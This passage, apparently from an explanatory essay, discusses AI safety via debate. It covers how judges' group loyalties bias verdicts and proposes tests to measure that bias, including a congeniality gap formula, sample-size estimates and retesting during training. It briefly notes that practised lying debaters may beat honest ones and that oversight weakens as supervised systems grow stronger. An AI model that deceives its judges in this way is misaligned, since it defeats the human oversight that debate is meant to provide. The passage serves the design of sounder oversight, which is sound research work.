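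These results came from topics such as supersonic aircraft, on which few people feel pressure to agree with a group. On human origins, someone may be very sure because everyone she knows agrees with her. If votes are weighted by confidence, one judge who is 90 per cent confident in the wrong answer outweighs two who are each 40 per cent confident in the right one. AISI's agenda suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. To do that on identity-linked questions, designers would have to measure calibration separately on questions whose correct answers are unwelcome to the judge, since someone who is well calibrated about aircraft may be overconfident about fossils.

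### Checking for congeniality

Before using a group's verdicts as rewards, designers could test the group on questions with known answers. They would first survey members who are not judging to find out which answers the group prefers. The judges would then answer each question, watch a debate on it and answer again. The main result would be how often the honest debater wins when the group prefers the true answer and how often it wins when the group does not.

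In the invented example, those rates are 85 and 45 per cent. The 40-point gap shows that the judges lean towards their group, but the 45 per cent matters more for training, because the honest debater loses on average when the rate is below 50 per cent. The judges' answers from before the debate show whether debate corrected or amplified their bias.

A gap might also arise because the uncongenial questions happen to be harder. To rule this out, two groups with opposite preferences could judge the same debates. Call the questions whose true answers suit group A the A questions, and those that suit group B the B questions. The effect of congeniality is then

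½ × [(A's accuracy − B's accuracy on A questions) + (B's accuracy − A's accuracy on B questions)].

The measure is how much better a group scores on its own questions than on the other group's, averaged over the two groups. If each group scores 85 per cent on its own questions and 45 per cent on the other's, the average is 40 points. If A scores 85 per cent on the A questions and 45 per cent on the B questions, while B scores 80 and 40, the average is zero, because both groups scored 40 points lower on the B questions.

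The test would need many debates. If the honest debater won 45 of 100 uncongenial debates, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the true win rate could easily be above half. With 400 debates and the same win rate, the margin would be about 5 points, or wider if each judge decided several debates.

Designers would also have to repeat the test as training goes on, because judges who pass it early could fail it later. Each repeat would need questions that the debaters have not trained on. Irving and Askell point out that honest debaters may beat inexperienced liars but lose to practised ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four oversight games, including one based on debate, in which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

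Judges who do well on settled questions may not do well on open ones. A new dispute may matter more to their friends than an old one, or the evidence may be thinner. Designers could check how well performance carries over by selecting judges using debates about evolution and climate change, then testing them on vaccines. The test conditions should match those in training. For example, if judges' names will appear beside their verdicts in training, they should appear in the test too.
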